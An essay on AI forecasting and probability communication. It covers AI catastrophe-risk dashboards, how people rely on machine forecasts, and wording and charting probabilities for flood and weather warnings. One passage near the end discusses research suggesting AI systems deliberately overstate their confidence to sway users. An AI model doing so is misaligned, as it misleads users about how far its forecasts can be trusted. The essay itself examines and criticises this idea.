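Good Judgment describes a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market prices as a main source. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. That one success is weak evidence that they forecast better, since a market at 92% has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the cut happens, and a perfect score is 0.

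Someone who looks up a market price of 36% and then gets 35% from an AI system may therefore have heard the same opinion twice. The systems may be more useful where no market exists, as with Alexander's question about colds. Metaculus's tournaments are somewhat reassuring here, because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. But the bots could still search for other people's predictions, and most of the questions resolved within a few months.

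### What an average score hides

A forecaster can be excellent on average and badly wrong about rare events. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term remains however good the forecast is, so the penalty for error is (q − p)². Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081. The second forecast is ten times too high, but the penalty for the first is more than 120 times larger.

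A user, however, can lose more by mistaking 0.1% for 1% than by mistaking 50% for 60%. The riverside shop owner's threshold for putting up the flood barriers is 10%, so the owner puts them up at either 50% or 60% and loses nothing by the error. But the threshold for moving stock upstairs is 0.2%, so if the forecast is 1% and the true probability is 0.1%, the owner spends 200 each time to save an average of 100.

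*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses two imaginary forecasters to illustrate the problem. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. That number assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in much the same way, and by my calculation roughly 80,000 questions would be enough.

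 Even that is far more than any AI system has answered. On ForecastBench, the longest records cover about 3,000 market questions.

A more direct check than the overall score is to count how often events given a 1% chance happen. If none of 300 such events happened, the rule of three would suggest that 1% was too high. The essay's conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of error is therefore too strong for ordinary rare events, such as a minister resigning in a given week, though it is right about catastrophes, because there is no such series of forecasts to count.

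Tournaments may reward exaggerating small probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that 38% of the winning bot makers in autumn 2025 set a minimum and a maximum on their bots' probabilities, and that those who did tended to score higher. These limits are sensible in a contest, because one misread news story can lead a bot to a confident mistake that wipes out a season's gains. But a bot with a minimum of 1% would give both a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-a-hundred event a probability of 1%.

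### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

These limits matter for a project that uses AI systems to forecast disasters. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts from four leading language models. Its headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The table compares the models' forecasts with those of experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier.

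| By the end of | AI-caused catastrophe, models | AI-caused catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe from any cause, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AI models make the project's forecasts weekly, each model does its own research and gives its sources, and the project is meant to supplement human forecasts. The institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their accuracy on ForecastBench. It also argues that they don't tire, can answer many more questions than people can, and can quickly take account of new events.

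The second and third reasons are good reasons to run the dashboard, but they don't make its numbers accurate. The first reason gives little support to the 0.47% figure. If the true figure were ten times lower, at 0.047%, the error would add about 0.000018 to the expected Brier score, which is too little to detect with any benchmark. Yet with a world population of eight billion, 0.47% implies an average of at least 3.8 million deaths and 0.047% about 380,000. That difference could determine whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

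The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the forecasts have. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as under 5%, not 6%, perhaps because of a weekly update. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would not know how easily it changes.

Harford sees an advantage in the dashboard's forecasts of smaller harms, such as incidents that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people. People can observe these incidents and may learn something from them about larger ones. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids this way, by counting thousands of small impacts and working out how frequency falls with size. But they have a physical theory connecting small impacts to large ones. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so a good record of forecasting billion-pound incidents would be encouraging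 but wouldn't show that the 6% is right.

The essay on existential risk argues more broadly against using such numbers in policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of success. The essay argues that extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, and that success at predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can predict extinction. A government has to explain why it restricts what people may do, and citing a forecast of 6% doesn't explain why.

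The essay was about human forecasts, but language models lack the same cases and theory that the human forecasters lacked. They can search more sources, but many of those sources will contain the same human guesses.

Its conclusion is harder to accept in full. De Neufville observes that every decision involves an implicit forecast. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can justify a probability for it is acting as if the probability were low. Officials can reasonably respond to the dashboard's figures by looking for cheap precautions and better evidence, which would be worthwhile whether the risk were 0.5% or 5%. The figures are a poor basis for a policy that makes sense at 6% but not at 2%, because the models and the experts differ by that much.

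It is also unclear whether the figures are more likely to be too high or too low. According to the essay, they are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters of its risks. But Alexander notes that forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too low. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern. Underestimating AI progress could make the dashboard's figures too low, because the models' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the models had predicted.

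### Giving people a machine's forecast

Accurate forecasts help only if people use them. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), Andrés Abeliuk and colleagues studied people who could see predictions from statistical models while forecasting geopolitical events. They used forecasts made without the models to estimate what people would otherwise have believed, and used that estimate to calculate how much weight people gave the models' predictions.

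People rarely trusted the models, and only the best forecasters trusted them in cases where the models were likely to do well. People also tended to choose models that agreed with what they already believed, rather than moving towards whatever number they saw, which is a different failure from automation bias. Users who accept only forecasts that match their beliefs will learn almost nothing from them but feel more certain.

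In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) had 991 participants answer forecasting questions with one of three conversational assistants. One used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on the methods of superforecasters. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third, for the control group, used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

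Both of the stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as the good one. A single unusual question may partly explain this. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data.

The poor assistant may have helped because it gave people useful facts, or because arguing with it made them think harder. Its forecasts, though worse than the good assistant's, may also have been better than those people would have made alone. Average accuracy doesn't show whether people used the assistant well, by taking the facts and discounting the overconfident numbers, or copied the numbers and did better only because their own guesses would have been worse. People who copied the numbers would do badly with a system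 that made larger errors.

Both experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026. When a system is more accurate than nearly all of its users, they do best by giving its forecasts more weight, and the reluctance that Abeliuk's team found does more harm. Blind copying does less harm on ordinary questions, but it remains dangerous on questions unlike those in the tests, and users may not notice when they have moved from one kind to the other.

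### Too much trust, too little or the wrong kind

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, raised several of these concerns when it launched a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) warned in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that probabilities from AI can lead to automation bias, and that forecasting can cause people to neglect unlikely disasters and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. The bot also had no way to refuse a question, so it gave a probability even when the question made no sense, and users could not tell from the number whether it had any basis.

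The same announcement called the bot "superhuman" on the basis of 177 past questions. The bot had been right on 87.7% of them, compared with 87.0% for the crowd on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the result did not hold up in an informal test on other questions, and that the bot had beaten the crowd's Brier score only after its forecasts, but not the crowd's, were statistically corrected. Anyone who believed the claim would have relied on the bot too much from the start.

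Alexander expects people to accept precise numbers more readily from a machine. If a person gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, others object that nobody can know that. The same number may sound natural from an AI because people already imagine computers thinking in exact figures, and they may also be less likely to suspect political bias. This guess is plausible and resembles the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found. But Alexander is pessimistic about how much difference it will make, because people with an AI on their phones still repeat claims that it could quickly correct.

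Alexander's own behaviour fits the second prediction better than the first. One AI system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, and another gave 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable, and admitted that this looked bad.

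The reason has some merit, given how often forecasters have been wrong about AI. But Alexander had been impressed when the same two systems gave 7% and 8.8% on a question about the common cold, which was also unusual and had a distant deadline. People who decide what a system is good at after seeing its answer can easily keep only the answers they agree with, as Abeliuk's forecasters tended to do.

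Alexander also didn't need to reject the numbers to keep supporting the treaty. A 1% chance of success can justify a large effort if success would be valuable enough and the effort raises the chance. The greater danger is that donors read 1% as "impossible" and withdraw, which would make the forecast more accurate only by lowering the treaty's chances. Phan and colleagues had this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in mind.

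Harford is less concerned with whether people believe an AI's forecast than with what they lose by not making it themselves. Harford argues that they miss the thinking that goes into a forecast, just as someone who has an AI write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. Planning exercises bring experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures. Harford also cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

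People can also get an accurate forecast for the wrong question. Harford retells the story of a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. A perfect forecast of the total would not have helped the company, because it had not thought seriously about whether that power would come from the mainframes it sold or from laptops and game consoles.

How much people lose depends on what they would have done without the AI. A government department that replaces a week of argument with an $8 forecast may lose a good deal. A newspaper reader curious about a new charity would never have spent a week on the question, so without the AI's 7% that reader would have had no forecast. De Neufville adds that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and that an AI system can keep answering such questions long after a human team would have become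 too expensive. Users who ask them could recover some of the thinking that Harford wants to preserve, but they can also press a button and get a number without asking anything further.

### When two AI forecasters agree

Alexander took some comfort from the second system's 8.8%, which was close to the first system's 7%. A human superforecaster then gave 5–10%. The value of such agreement, which feels like confirmation, depends on whether the forecasters could have made the same mistake.

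If two forecasters' errors have the same typical size a and a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

a × √((1 + r) / 2)

Averaging the two forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With a correlation of 1, the second forecast adds nothing.

The best estimate also changes if two systems that agree used separate evidence. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and two systems each give one such event an 8% chance. If their evidence is entirely different, combining the forecasts with Bayes' rule gives about 3%. If they read the same articles, the estimate stays at 8%. A user who becomes surer of exactly 8% because the forecasts agree does not yet know which case applies.

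AI forecasters are prone to making the same mistakes because their language models learned from much of the same text, and they search the same news and look up the same markets. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes developers who added xAI's model Grok to their systems because its errors were less like those of the other models.

However, the systems' errors differ, so adding a second good system helps. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A second system is especially useful for catching blunders that only one of them makes, such as misreading a question or confusing millions with billions. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, though probably more because of the weaker bots than because of shared mistakes.

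The four models behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 differ fivefold, so they are not copies of one another, but taking the median would not remove an error that all four share. The human superforecaster in Alexander's test was a better check than a third AI system would have been, although less so if she had used AI for her research, as de Neufville notes top forecasters now do. The two treaty forecasts had no human forecast to check them against. If AI systems generally underestimate how fast AI will advance, and faster progress would push governments towards a treaty, both forecasts could be too low for the same reason.

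## How should a probability be worded and drawn?

A weather service that calculates a 20% chance of frost can publish the 20%, publish only its best guess of the temperature, or tell people what to do. Many forecasters have avoided publishing probabilities because they expect the public to misread them. In experiments, people usually make better decisions when they are given the probability. But seeing a low probability can make them too relaxed about an event that would do a lot of damage.

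### With the number or without it

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes experiments, supervised by Susan Joslyn, in which students managed a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. The students made 120 of these decisions and could win a little real money by making them well.

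In the first experiment, all 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage ("a 20% chance"), the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost than the best possible ones.

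| What students saw | Average extra cost per night | Average trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

The advice was perfect, so a student who always followed it would have had no extra cost. Students often ignored it, perhaps because most of the salting it recommended turned out to be unnecessary. Explaining how the advice worked, or why it would pay off in the long run, did not significantly reduce their costs.

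In a later experiment with a 20% threshold, adding the chance of freezing to the advice cut the average cost from $1,050 a night to $991, and students followed the advice more often. Reducing false alarms by recommending salt only at 30% or above made no significant difference. This is a good argument against raising the threshold for warnings to protect their credibility, at least when the forecaster could publish the probability instead.

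The figures in the table come from students who began with fairly accurate forecasts. Among those who began with a run of poor ones, the format made no significant difference. Seeing a probability also did little to help students judge when to salt. When the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, just high enough to justify salting, those who saw a probability salted less often than those who did not. Students who reported a cutoff for salting put it at about 31% on average, and only two of the 155 who saw a probability mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

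The UK Met Office has argued for publishing probabilities. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the Met Office, Mylne (2023) concludes that people understand probabilities and make better decisions with them if they are presented well. Mylne and Roberts (2024) make the same case to other meteorologists in *People don't understand probabilities*. Mylne's review relies heavily on an earlier one by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, who found 327 relevant studies. They report that nearly all the studies they reviewed favoured probabilities over forecasts without them, but some of those studies measured trust or understanding instead of decisions.

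The Met Office also ran its own test, an online game with 8,220 players (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019, *The Met Office Weather Game*). Players helped an ice-cream seller choose the three shifts with the least chance of rain. Adding probabilities did not confuse anyone when the weather symbols were enough to find the answer. When players needed the probabilities, those who saw percentages did best, and a rating of low, medium or high helped hardly more than the symbol alone.

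The game had many more players than the salting experiments, and not all of them were students, but it tested an easier skill. A player who can see that 40% is lower than 50% can choose the right shift without knowing whether a 40% chance of rain is worth worrying about.

### Words or numbers

Organisations that don't want to publish a number often use a word instead. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, cite studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. Interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%.

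Some organisations have tried to solve this by defining their words. NATO's intelligence standard uses "likely" for 60–90% and "unlikely" for 10–40%. But the definitions do little good if readers don't look at them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. When the official range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up helped much less. In a pilot study, only four of 12 people noticed the pop-up.

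The 66% understates how well people understood the brackets, because people scored lower if they gave a narrower range than the official one. The official range for "likely" was 55–80%, so someone who answered 60–70% would score only 40%, although their whole answer lay inside it.

Adding a word to the number may not help. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people a forecast in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers alone worked as well as the combination, and both worked better than words alone. They also describe a study in which people overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effects much more when they read "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the figure.

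Mylne still recommends using both words and numbers, so that people who are less comfortable with numbers can use the forecast. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Mandel and Irwin tested whether readers knew which probability the writer meant, and a reader who knows that may still wonder whether it is high. But a writer who adds a word makes that judgment for the reader. Under NATO's standard, a 4% chance of a flood is "highly unlikely", which sounds like a reason to do nothing even to someone who could save 100,000 by spending 200.

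"Likely" also changes its meaning when it describes an amount. In *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed people a bell-shaped curve of a road's possible costs, centred on £110 million, and asked what range experts would call "likely". The average answer was £87–132 million. Other people, asked for the range of "most likely" costs, gave almost the same answer, £91–136 million. If costs follow a normal curve fitted to the project's original estimates, each range has only about an even chance of containing the true cost.

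People seem to use "likely" for the most typical amounts, however probable those are, which can mislead the next reader. People who heard only that costs of £100–120 million were "likely" gave that range a higher probability than the first groups gave their own, wider ranges. On the same curve, its chance is about 23%. Someone who reads that a river's "likely" peak is 3 to 3.5 metres could therefore be far too sure that it won't go higher.

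Despite these problems, one study of tweets by the US National Weather Service found that 99.9% of its probability forecasts used words. Mandel and Irwin report that forecasters find words easier to produce and think readers can't handle numbers. They may also want to protect themselves or avoid making a guess look scientific, like the experts and intelligence analysts described earlier. But a forecaster who is unsure can say "about 20%" or "10–30%", which shows readers how vague the forecast is. People who receive forecasts generally prefer numbers. In interviews for the Met Office, members of the public liked "chance of" with a percentage, although some thought a figure like 73% was too precise.

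### Naming the event and giving both sides

Much of the confusion about rain forecasts comes from not knowing which event the percentage describes, so the obvious remedy is to say what would happen, where and by when. This may help forecasters too. Stephens and colleagues cite an Australian study in which 79% of the public but only 55% of weather forecasters chose the intended meaning of a rain probability.

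Naming the reference class should help for the same reason. The best evidence is Juanchich and Sirota's survey about computer simulations. But they changed the wording of the answers, not the forecast, so the survey doesn't show how people would read a forecast that mentioned simulations.

Another remedy is to give the chance of both outcomes, as in "20% chance of rain, 80% chance of no rain". Some people read the 20% as the share of the area that will get wet, which would mean that rain is certain somewhere. Stating the chance of no rain makes that reading less plausible, and in a 2009 experiment by Joslyn and colleagues, it significantly reduced this kind of mistake. A forecast that names only one outcome can also seem to predict that outcome, and naming both prevents this.

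When the probability is small, though, stating the chance that the event won't happen could distract people from the warning. A "96% chance of no flood" sounds like an all-clear, so it would be a poor headline for people who should be moving their stock upstairs.

### Frequencies, "1 in X" and the 100-year flood

Unlike a percentage, a frequency such as "4 in 100" requires the writer to say 100 of what. Frequencies also make some calculations easier, such as working out how many flagged patients are ill. Experts on medical risk such as Gigerenzer have often recommended them.

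For a single forecast, the advantage of frequencies over percentages mostly disappears. LeClerc found no significant difference between the two in the salting game, and Mylne calls the wider evidence equivocal. Stephens and colleagues cite a study in which people understood weather forecasts better as percentages. This may be because Americans are used to percentages, or because frequencies suit diseases better, since it is easier to picture 100 patients than 100 versions of tomorrow.

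Frequencies can also mislead when readers count the wrong things, as some emergency managers may have done with "1 out of every 10 homes". A forecaster who means 4 in 100 simulated years should therefore say "years", because readers may otherwise think the number refers to houses.

In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X" than as an equal ratio with bigger numbers, so 1 in 200 seems worse than 5 in 1,000. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues later confirmed the effect but found it smaller than first reported. "1 in X" also makes risks harder to compare, because a bigger X means a smaller risk. For example, "4 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 in a normal year" is easier to follow than "1 in 25, compared with 1 in 100 in a normal year".

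Hydrologists often use a version of "1 in X" called the return period. A "10-year flood" has a 10% chance of happening each year, but the name suggests that one comes every ten years. *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn, 2017) tested whether people read it that way. In the study, which the American Meteorological Society describes in *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, 243 students saw a diagram of an imaginary creek with flood levels labelled by return period, yearly percentage or only a letter. Some students read that a 10-year flood had happened last year, and others that the last one was ten years ago.

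Students who saw return periods thought another flood was more likely if there had not been one for ten years, as if one were due. Those who saw only letters made the opposite mistake and expected another flood soon after the last one. The time since the last flood had the least effect on students who saw percentages, and a second survey of 803 people online showed the same pattern. People who saw percentages still tended to overestimate the risk, but the results are fairly strong evidence for using a yearly percentage instead of a return period.

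### Pictures

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100 or 1,000, with some in a different colour. For a 4% chance, the designer colours four of 100 squares. Readers can count the coloured squares to get the exact figure, or see at a glance that most of the grid is blank. Mylne reports many studies, mostly from medicine, in which icon arrays helped people understand a risk or made them more likely to avoid it. They seem to be most helpful to people with weak number skills. But avoiding a risk isn't always the right decision, so only the improved understanding is clearly a benefit.

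A quantile dotplot does a similar job for an amount, such as the height of a river. Suppose a forecaster expects the river to peak at 3 metres, and the forecast's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre. To draw the plot, the forecaster

1. divides the distribution into 20 slices, each with a 5% chance of containing the actual peak;
2. marks the middle value of each slice, which gives 2.02 metres for the lowest, 2.28 for the next, and so on up to 3.98;
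3. draws a dot above each value on a scale of river heights, and stacks dots that would overlap.

The dots pile up around 3 metres and thin out on both sides. If the river overflows at 3.5 metres, the reader counts the dots beyond that point. There are three, so the chance of a flood is about 15% (the exact figure is 16%). A shop owner who acts when the chance is above 10% only needs to check whether there are more than two such dots.

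Matthew Kay and colleagues tested dotplots in 2016 with forecasts of bus arrival times. People's estimates of the probabilities varied a little less with dots than with a smooth curve. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues, which Joslyn and Savelli describe, people decided when to go to the bus stop. They chose better times when shown the uncertainty than when shown a single arrival time, and dotplots were among the best displays. But a line of text giving just one probability did about as well in some conditions.

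Twenty dots are also too few to show small probabilities. Each dot represents 5%, so a 4% chance is less than one dot. The designer could use 50 dots instead, with two of them beyond the flood level.

Readers may not notice that a picture is about uncertainty at all. Savelli and Joslyn drew a bracket around a forecast temperature to show the range the actual temperature would probably fall in. Although a key explained the bracket, 36% of people thought its ends were the day's high and low. Blurred ends, broken lines and a more prominent key did not help. When the researchers replaced the picture with text giving the same information, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

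In one study, a third of the professional forecasters also made this mistake, reading darker colours on a map as more rain when the colours showed a higher chance of rain. Most experiments on pictures would miss this mistake, because the researchers begin by telling people that the picture shows uncertainty.

FiveThirtyEight tried a similar display in its 2020 election forecast. It put a grid of maps at the top, each with a different possible result, so readers could see some in which the less likely candidate won. It isn't clear that this taught them much about the probability. When Alex Kale, Kay and Jessica Hullman showed people two sets of possible payoffs as an animation, viewers could have counted how often one beat the other, but many seem to have guessed the probability from the gap between the averages. Readers of an election forecast could likewise notice who is ahead on most of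 the maps and ignore the rest.

### Something to compare it with

Few people know whether 4% is high for a flood. The chemical plant experiments suggested giving several familiar risks for comparison, but the choice of examples matters, since people in the extinction survey seem to have been drawn to the lowest risk on the list. Comparing the forecast with the normal risk of the same event avoids that choice.

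LeClerc tested this with a rare cold snap, a night when the temperature might fall to 0°F. Students could buy a special salt for $2,000 or risk a $12,000 penalty if it got that cold. Some students saw only the expected temperature, some also saw the percentage, and some saw a comparison, such as "the odds are 6 times greater" than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought the salt.

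| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With the percentage | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Students were much less careful when they saw the percentage than when they saw the temperature alone. This is the clearest case of harm from showing the percentage, and it fits the cutoff of about 31% that students reported in the first experiment.

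LeClerc put the action threshold at 17% and concluded that the comparison made people overcautious at 10%. That threshold seems too high. The night was almost certain to be below freezing, so students needed at least the ordinary $1,000 salt. The special salt cost only $1,000 more, so the threshold is 1,000 / 12,000, or about 8%. Buying the special salt was therefore right in every row, and the comparison produced the best decisions throughout.

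The comparison alone still doesn't show how large the risk is, because "six times greater" could describe a rise from 3% to 18% or from one in a million to six in a million. Students also did worse with comparisons than with percentages on ordinary nights. A forecaster can make the size of the risk clear by giving both percentages, as in "4% this year, compared with 1% in a normal year".

Stating a risk over a longer period is another way to make a small number easier to judge, and the experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues show that it can lead more people to protect themselves. But a forecaster can extend one year's risk over many years this way only if the risk stays the same each year. If the chance of a flood were 4% every year, the chance over 30 years would be 1 − 0.96^30, or 71%. If it is 4% this year because the ground is unusually wet and 1% in each of the next 29 years, the chance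 over 30 years is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99^29, or 28%, and a forecast of 71% would be far too high.

### Rewriting a flood forecast

Suppose the riverside shop owner reads "4% chance of a major flood this year". The owner can't tell where the flood would be, how high the water would rise or whether 4% is unusual.

A forecast should first name the event: "There is a 4% chance that the river will rise above 5 metres at Mill Bridge at least once in 2027. At that level, water enters the shops on Mill Street." This wording is meant to keep a shop owner from reading the 4% as the chance of a flood somewhere in the county. There is strong evidence that people misunderstand which event a probability refers to, but less evidence that any particular wording prevents it.

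The forecast then gives the reference class and says how often the event did and did not happen: "Out of every 100 simulations of the year, 4 had a flood like this and 96 did not." This should stop readers from thinking that 4% of the town will flood, or that a flood is certain and only its size is in doubt. The evidence is moderate. It comes from one survey about simulations and one experiment on stating both outcomes, and both were about rain.

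The forecast then needs a comparison, such as "In a normal year, the chance is about 1%," to keep readers from treating 4% as zero. In LeClerc's cold-snap experiment, a comparison had a very large effect, but each student made only one such decision, and the comparison was in odds instead of percentages.

Finally, the forecast can help the owner decide whether 4% is high enough to act on. Protection that would prevent 100,000 of damage is worth 4% of that, or 4,000, on average. There is only weak evidence that showing owners this calculation would change their decisions, because students in the salting game benefited little from an explanation of the threshold. They did well when given both advice and a probability, but that experiment had no group given only the probability, so it doesn't show how much the advice added.

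The full forecast would read:

> There is a 4% chance that the river will rise above 5 metres at Mill Bridge at least once in 2027. At that level, water enters the shops on Mill Street. In a normal year, the chance is about 1%. Out of every 100 simulations of the year, 4 had a flood like this and 96 did not. If protecting your property for the year would prevent 100,000 of damage in such a flood, it is worth paying up to about 4,000 on average, or more if a flood would ruin you.

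The comparison is now in the first paragraph because many people will stop reading there, and few would follow a link to find it. An icon array of 100 squares, labelled as simulated years, would fit beside the second paragraph. It would probably help people who are less comfortable with numbers, though most of the evidence for this is from medicine.

The forecast leaves out the phrase "highly unlikely", which would encourage the owner to ignore the forecast. It also avoids the term "25-year flood", because someone whose shop flooded last year might then feel safe until 2050.

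## What keeps people from relying too much on a forecast?

The shop owner can learn from the rewritten flood forecast what the 4% refers to, but not how far to trust the forecaster. To influence that trust directly, a forecaster can show how reliable the system is, and an employer can ask staff for their own estimate before they see the forecast, train them, or make them answer for their decisions. Several of these measures reduce errors when the system is wrong, but they have improved overall accuracy much less, partly because they also lead people to ignore good advice.

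### Showing how reliable the system is

Suppose the owner gets a 15% flood forecast along with its record: "We have given forecasts of about 15% on 200 occasions, and floods followed 10 of them." The owner can see that floods follow only about 5% of such forecasts, which is below the 10% at which the barriers are worth putting up. The record is long enough to act on because the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 9%, and that whole range is below 10%.

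Experiments have mostly tested simpler displays, such as a system's overall accuracy or its confidence in one answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate. They changed their own predictions in only a minority of cases. But everyone saw the accuracy rate, so the study can't show whether seeing it made a difference.

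A track record might matter more to prison officials in Catalonia, who use a system called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the inmates it rates high risk go on to reoffend, and the system doesn't show officials this figure. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with RisCanvi just 3.2% of the time. That rate also covers low ratings, which may usually be right, so it doesn't prove over-reliance. But an official who thinks "high risk" means "more likely than not" would learn a lot from the 18% figure.

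Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested displays of confidence in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, and could then change their answers. The advice was right on half of the puzzles and carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven others, the reverse was true. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the first group and by only 2 on the second.

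The misleading labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance, but under-reliance was the bigger problem. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the right advice was labeled low-confidence. Those who started with the right answer usually kept it, even when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence.

The researchers call the first group of puzzles "calibrated", but in the usual sense of the word, a calibrated system that says 70% is still wrong 30% of the time. Here the labels showed exactly when to follow the advice, so the 20-point gain is probably more than ordinary calibration could achieve. The experiment also had no group without labels. Since nearly half of the high and low labels were misleading, people might have done as well without any.

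People's opinions of the advice were a poor guide to its quality. On a four-point scale, they rated its usefulness at 2.48 when it was labelled high-confidence and 1.87 when it was labelled low-confidence. Whether the label fitted the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its system by such ratings would have a reason to make the system express more confidence.

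Some researchers have suggested that systems exaggerate their confidence on purpose. In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Exaggeration can help if people give advice too little weight. Suppose a user starts at 50%, should end up at 70%, and moves only halfway towards any forecast. An honest forecast of 70% gets this user to 60%, and an exaggerated 90% gets them to 70%. But a user who adopts the exaggerated forecast outright ends up at 90%, and anyone who checks the record will find that the system's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time.

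### When calibrated confidence is not enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated system can leave sensible users unable to make the best decisions. This can happen because users also have their own view of each case, and a system that is calibrated on average may not be calibrated among the cases they feel sure about.

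The table applies the pattern from their proof to 600 imaginary patients. It shows how many patients in each group are ill.

| System's probability of illness | Doctor has low confidence that the patient is ill | Moderate confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| 50% | no patients | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 80% | no patients | no patients | 80 of 100 |

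The system is calibrated, because its forecasts match the share of patients who are ill in each row, which is 40% (120 of 300) in the top row, 50% (100 of 200) in the middle row and 80% (80 of 100) in the bottom row. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because the share of patients who are ill rises with it, from 20% to 50% to 60%.

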